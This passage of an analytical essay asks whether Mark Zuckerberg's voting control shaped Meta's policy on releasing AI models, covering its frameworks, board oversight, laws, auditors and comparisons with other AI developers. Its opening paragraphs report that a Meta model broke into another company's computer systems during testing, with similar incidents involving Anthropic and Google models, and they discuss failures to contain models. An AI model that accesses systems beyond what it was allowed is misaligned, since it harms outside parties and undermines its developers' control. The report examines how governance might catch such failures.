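CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that one of Meta's models had entered another company's computer systems while Meta was testing it, and Meta confirmed the incident. Models from Anthropic and Google were involved in similar incidents that summer, so the problem was not limited to Meta or to companies with a controlling founder.

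Rules about releases could not have prevented this, because the model did the damage before Meta had decided whether to release it. In its April framework, Meta recognises that loss of control can happen while a model is used only inside the company. But Meta had listed failure to contain a model among the risks that needed more research, and had not yet set a threshold for it. The framework does call for reporting critical incidents and updating a model's safety report after a major one.

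The incident also exposes a gap in Zuckerberg's promise to the directors. They are to approve criteria for releasing models and review the releases, but a company must test a dangerous model before it knows whether the model is fit to release. Under the April framework, Wang and his staff approve the conditions of those tests, such as whether the model can reach the internet. If the board's new role covers only releases, the directors would have no specific duty to examine the kind of failure that occurred.

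### Laws, auditors and the White House accord

Outside rules are harder for Zuckerberg to change. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Meta's April framework. Fines of that size are negligible for Meta, but the law could matter more because it makes breaking a promise in the framework a legal violation, which gives shareholders much stronger grounds to sue directors who ignored it.

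The European Union can impose larger penalties. Its AI Act sets special safety duties for models that pose systemic risk, which it generally presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Meta's figure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption for open-source models does not cover the most powerful ones. Publishing the weights would therefore not release Meta from these duties. Kitson put the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or about $6 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. The European Commission can also require an assessment before release. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, but it still has to obey the law.

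In the United States, Zuckerberg would rather work with the government than submit to what his essay called "a rigid process and review timeline". He proposed that laboratories give officials versions of new models still in training, along with engineers to help protect important computer systems. The government could then prepare for a model's abilities without delaying its release. This would help with a closed model that Meta could still adjust, but it would not give officials the right to stop Meta from publishing a model's weights.

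On 29 September 2026, Meta and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord's commitments are voluntary and include outside audits, whose reports go to the companies' boards for review. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Meta and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

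Meta could legally abandon a voluntary accord, but Zuckerberg has reasons to keep the administration's goodwill. He wants looser rules on training data and faster approval for data centres and power plants, and officials might be less willing to grant either if he had just broken a promise to them.

An auditor would also give the directors an opinion from someone who does not work for Wang, which they need if they are ever to refuse a release. That opinion would add little if the auditor only checked that Meta had filled in the right forms, but an auditor allowed to repeat the tests on a fine-tuned model could challenge the rating itself. The auditors must be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so Meta may have to hire its auditor before it knows exactly what standards the auditor will apply.

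## Would Meta have made the same choices without founder control?

Meta's own rules, its directors and outside auditors have so far put few firm limits on what Zuckerberg can release. But a chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss might have made the same policy changes, so the lack of limits doesn't prove that his voting control caused them.

The fairest comparison is with an imaginary Meta in which every share carries one vote and nothing else is different. Zuckerberg would still be its founder and chief executive, and the company would still depend on advertising. He would have about 13.5% of the votes, more than twice as many as BlackRock, the next largest holder in Meta's proxy statement. But the other shareholders could together outvote him and elect directors who would replace him.

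### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that Meta would not have changed its release policy as it did without founder control. A weaker version is that control made the changes faster or larger. Control may also have made no difference, in which case a chief executive with ordinary shares would have published Llama 2, closed Muse Spark and returned to open weights at about the same times.

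Zuckerberg's voting control was necessary only if someone would have stopped one of these changes, and could have, at a company with ordinary shares. If directors or investors would only have delayed him or made him spend less, that supports the weaker version of the claim.

Zuckerberg's share of the votes hardly changed, so it cannot explain why Meta released Llama 3 openly in 2024 but kept Muse Spark closed in 2026. The cause must include something that did change, such as the competition, Meta's plans for making money, its staff or Zuckerberg's opinions.

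Zuckerberg's voting control could still have been a precondition for Meta's choices. It also makes his opinions matter more. If he changes his mind about open weights, that is usually enough to change what Meta does, while a chief executive who needed several other people to agree might not be able to change the company's approach.

### Checking the other explanations

If commercial strategy drove the policy, Meta should publish a model's weights when it isn't selling access to the model and withhold them when it is. If the policy came mainly from Meta trailing its rivals, Meta should publish while it is behind, because a free model can win users that a second-best paid one would not, and stop once it catches up. If Zuckerberg acted on conviction, the policy should be fairly steady, and he should sometimes keep it even when it hurts Meta. If he acted out of concern for safety, Meta should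 withhold its most dangerous models and be able to say what the danger is.

Meta also has no legal duty to a public mission, so its charter did not prevent any change. But its legal form stayed the same throughout and therefore, like founder control, cannot explain the timing.

| Explanation | Llama 2 published, July 2023 | Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Muse Glimmer published, August 2026 | Muse Spark Open published, October 2026 |
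|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial strategy | Fits: Meta did not sell access itself | Fits: Meta was preparing to sell access | Fits: a small model could attract developers | Fits: Meta was selling Wonder, and the licence limited resale |
| Position behind rivals | Fits | Poor fit: Meta was still behind | Fits | Mixed: Meta had nearly caught up, but published an older model |
| Zuckerberg's convictions | Fits | Poor fit | Fits | Mixed: Meta kept its best model closed |
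| Safety concern | Mixed: he thought current models too limited to worry about | Mixed: Meta named no danger that ruled out publication | Fits: Meta judged the model safe to publish | Mixed: Meta added safety training, but published a later version of the model it had withheld in April |
| No duty to a public mission | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |
| Founder control | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |

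Commercial strategy explains Meta's choices best, but partly because one can find a business reason for almost anything a company does. The explanation would fail if Meta published its best model while selling access to it, which Meta has not done. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that other prominent developers also use revenue thresholds in their licences to make hosting companies share their income. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open therefore looks more like a common business practice than one founder's invention, which gives the commercial explanation some further support.

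Recruitment was also a commercial consideration. City AM's *Meta's Llama* called openness a "recruitment magnet", and Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that he saw his August 2026 essay partly as a recruiting pitch (Heath 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). Meta could attract engineers with money instead, as it did in 2025, so openness was useful for recruitment but hardly essential.

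Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 counts against the theory that Meta publishes its models when it is behind. Meta was behind at the time, and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* described investors waiting to see whether the model would narrow the gap with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's decision to keep the weights of Muse Wonder in October fits the theory better, because by then Meta had a model that could compete. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder on standard tests behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

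Zuckerberg's convictions are harder to dismiss than some of his critics think, because he did not invent the central argument of his 2026 essay to promote Muse Glimmer. He was already saying in 2023 that "we'll need a diverse array of AIs" because people have different interests, The Decoder reported. In an interview before the essay came out, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

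His actions fit these views less well. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) quotes his July 2026 call for "openness and putting the power of tech into more people's hands". Meta began charging for access to a closed model the same month. In October Meta said it was releasing Muse Spark Open because "we want everyone to have access to the best models", three days after launching a better model without publishing its weights. His convictions may well have helped bring Meta back to open weights, but they have not yet led him to publish a model when doing so would cost Meta a lot.

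Safety concerns can explain a short delay in publishing Muse Spark much better than they can explain a change of policy. If the model was too dangerous to publish in April, version 1.2 should have been too dangerous in October, unless the safeguards had improved. Meta did add safety training, but it needed only ten weeks to prepare the open version, and Lambert thinks the training lowered the model's score by only about one point on an index that combines many tests.

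### Four other companies

Alphabet, Google's parent, has founder control too. Fortune (2016) noted that Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled it through multiple-vote shares like Zuckerberg's, and they still had just over half the votes in early 2025, although neither is chief executive. Google has kept the weights of its main Gemini models private since the first ones were released in December 2023. In February 2024 it began publishing smaller models, called Gemma, and in August 2026 Meta was comparing Muse Glimmer with Gemma models of similar size, according to Heath. Google therefore adopted a policy of opening small models and keeping large ones closed more than two years before Meta did. During those years the two founder-controlled companies had opposite policies for their best models, and the obvious difference between them was that Google sold access to Gemini through its cloud business.

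Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its biggest holders are fund managers with less than a tenth of the shares each. It has still published many of its small Phi models, including Phi-3 in 2024 and Phi-4 in 2025, under a standard open-source licence. Its shareholders did not prevent that, but they had little reason to object, because Phi-4 has only 14 billion weights and Microsoft was earning far more from selling access to OpenAI's closed models. Microsoft is a more useful comparison on spending. It planned to put about $80 billion into AI data centres in the year to June 2025, more than Meta's entire capital spending in calendar 2025, under a chief executive whom shareholders could remove.

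OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, a right it kept when the company reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its main language models closed. Fortune (2023) described it as having gone back on its open-source origins. In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, six days after Zuckerberg's letter warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. OpenAI therefore moved away from openness despite its public mission, and later opened some models without a controlling founder. Chief executives can also sometimes keep their jobs without voting control. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

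DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, is even more firmly under its founder's control than Meta. Company records from early 2025 showed Liang Wenfeng holding about 84% of it. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, and it has kept publishing weights, including those of V4.1 Flash, which Lambert considers about as good as Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so selling access does not force a company to keep its weights private. But DeepSeek has a hedge fund's backing and started without Meta's huge audience. Open weights also helped it win foreign users who might not have trusted a Chinese company's servers with their data.

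Founder control does not guarantee that a company will publish its best models, as Alphabet shows, and companies without it can publish weights, as Microsoft and OpenAI have. These cases are much weaker evidence on whether founder control makes openness more likely, because the companies are few and also differ in business, size and country, any of which could explain their choices. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the weights of a model that was among the best in the world at the time, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Perhaps only a founder with secure control would take that risk, or only a company that did not sell access to its models.

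A better test would need a large advertising company with leading AI models and ordinary voting shares, but none exists. Nvidia's incentives are closer to Meta's than most companies' are. It has no controlling shareholder, and it publishes its Nemotron models while making its money from the chips that run them. This supports the commercial explanation, but it is only one case.

### Praise for the founder and suspicion of his motives

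People who credit Zuckerberg's control usually credit it for Meta's speed. Nick Clegg spoke of a short line of command, and Erik Meijer of turning a supertanker. Goldman reports that insiders thought Zuckerberg's personal involvement was the main reason for Meta's speed and focus. LeCun told her that a gamble of this size needed a leader willing to take big risks, though he also credited Meta's very profitable core business.

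Most of this would also be true of a forceful founder with ordinary shares. Meijer said Zuckerberg was "a little bit like a cult hero" inside the company, which would make employees follow him however many votes he had. Clegg's point depends more on control, since a chief executive who might lose a vote has to spend time persuading people. But Meta wasn't much faster than OpenAI. Meta released Llama 2 about four and a half months after LLaMA leaked. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI published its open models six months later, after delaying them for more safety tests.

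Zuckerberg made a better argument for the importance of his votes in a 2015 exchange quoted by Fortune (2015), where he wrote that with control "it is very difficult for investors to fire you". That job security would remove one reason for him to avoid open weights, though it would not make them more attractive to him.

Other commentators think Meta's openness was opportunistic. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the August releases as a new attempt to rescue a struggling strategy. Fortune (2026) put more weight on the Chinese open models approaching the best American ones. Dave Lee of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Zuckerberg's plea to liberate AI* (2026), was the harshest. He wrote that Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had "failed to build a competitive one".

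Lee wrote this in August, and two months later Meta had a competitive model and kept it closed, as his argument implied it would. This supports his argument more than if he had made it afterwards. But it doesn't show that Meta publishes only models it cannot sell. In July 2024 the largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed models on several tests, and Meta published it at launch. By 2026 Meta was also selling access to its models, so the change in its business explains both decisions better than its rank among AI companies does.

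### Where control probably mattered

The best argument that Zuckerberg's control was necessary is that, with ordinary shares, he might have lost his job in the winter of 2022, after Meta's share price collapsed. A successor would then have decided what to do with the first LLaMA, which the Paris researchers had nearly finished. Someone hired to repair the company after years of scandal would have had good reason to listen to the legal staff, and might have kept Llama for approved researchers.

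But Zuckerberg might have kept his job even without voting control. He soon conceded much of what investors wanted, and the share price recovered. A successor might also have published Llama, because LeCun's laboratory had a long tradition of open research and Brad Gerstner, the most prominent unhappy investor, wanted Meta to concentrate more on AI. If there was a one-in-three chance that shareholders would have forced Zuckerberg out, and an even chance that his successor would have kept Llama 2 closed, then the probability that control made the difference is one in six. Both inputs are guesses, and a reader who thinks dismissal was nearly certain could reasonably arrive at a probability close to one in two.

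Even without voting control, Zuckerberg could probably have published Llama 2 if he had kept his job. The executives who opposed it worked for him, investors did not object, and boards rarely vote on a product's licence. He might have been more cautious if the board could have dismissed him, especially after two senators had complained about the first model. That caution seems more likely to have delayed the release by some months than to have prevented it.

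Zuckerberg's voting control probably had a larger effect in 2025, though more on spending and hiring than on release policy. He made the $14.3 billion Scale AI deal just after Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and kept raising AI spending after the share price fell in October. Microsoft has made investments of this size without founder control, including at least $10 billion in OpenAI, but its investors were seeing results. A chief executive with Meta's record that year and no voting majority would probably have had to spend less or explain more. That could have delayed or weakened Muse Spark.

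Zuckerberg did not need voting control to close Muse Spark, because investors wanted to see income from AI. Without that control, Meta might even have closed its models sooner, in which case the control prolonged the open period. The releases of August and October 2026 were also easy to defend to investors, because Muse Glimmer was small, and Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's newest model and had a licence that protected sales.

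The claim that Zuckerberg's control was necessary is weak for each individual release decision, and it depends mostly on what would have happened in the winter of 2022 without it. His control more plausibly increased hiring and spending and sped up some decisions. It may have made no difference to the move to a closed model in April 2026 or to the two later releases.

### Can developers rely on one person's openness?

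Even if Zuckerberg's control did little to cause Meta's openness, it may have made that openness less dependable. In 2024 *The Zuckerberg mankini* reported on a campaign for a precise definition of open-source AI. Mark Surman, head of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, said such a definition would let developers use models like Llama without being "at the whim" of Zuckerberg's goodwill.

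Developers had a lot at stake. Lambert told Goldman that year that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. After April 2025, developers waited sixteen months for Meta to publish the weights of another main language model. *Life After Llama* noted their concern when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. They could keep using the old models, but these fell further behind every month. Lambert wrote that without new releases from Meta and Reflection, an American start-up, Chinese companies would have had more than twenty open-weight models better than any Western one by October 2026.

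Surman's remedy would have helped with only part of this, because a clear licence can guarantee what people may do with an existing model but can't make a company publish the next one. Zuckerberg's freedom to change his mind matters most for those future releases. He had been frank about keeping that freedom, and City AM later interpreted his 2024 remarks to Dwarkesh Patel as a hint that Meta might start selling its models.

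Zuckerberg's control can protect an open policy as well as endanger it. Investors cannot force him to close the models, and they cannot install a chief executive with a different policy unless he agrees. So whether his control makes the policy less dependable depends on how often other people would have blocked a reversal or caused one.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the chief executive wants to end open releases. If the chief executive is a founder whom nobody can overrule, the policy has about a 51% chance of lasting three years. If a board blocks half of these attempts, the yearly risk falls to 10%. But boards also replace chief executives. If that adds a 5% risk that a successor ends the policy, the yearly risk is about 15%, and the policy has a 61% chance of lasting three years. If the board blocks only one attempt in ten, the yearly risk is about 23%, and the chance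 of lasting three years is 46%, lower than under the founder.

These numbers are invented, but they show that spreading power makes a policy more dependable only if someone would use that power to defend it. Ordinary directors might not, since most are there to protect shareholders. A board that cared about income from AI might have welcomed the move to a closed model with Muse Spark, or asked for it earlier. OpenAI had a public mission and no controlling founder, and it also turned away from openness.

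Under Zuckerberg's control, nothing holds Meta to his promises about future models except his continued agreement and the embarrassment of breaking them. After the August essay, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, asked whether Meta would follow through this time. The question was reasonable because the company had withdrawn an earlier promise. In 2009 Facebook said that users' votes on its policies would bind it if at least 30% of active users took part. When it proposed ending the system in 2012, about 88% of voters were opposed, but fewer than 700,000 people voted, short of the roughly 300 million required, and Facebook ended the votes.

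Meta has also given up control of an open project before. In September 2022 it handed the PyTorch programming framework to a foundation whose board included representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. Meta can no longer close PyTorch or change its direction alone. It has made no such arrangement for Llama or Muse, and one would be harder to design. A foundation can maintain software with volunteers and engineers on loan from its members, but training a new Muse model is very expensive, and Meta would still have to pay for it.
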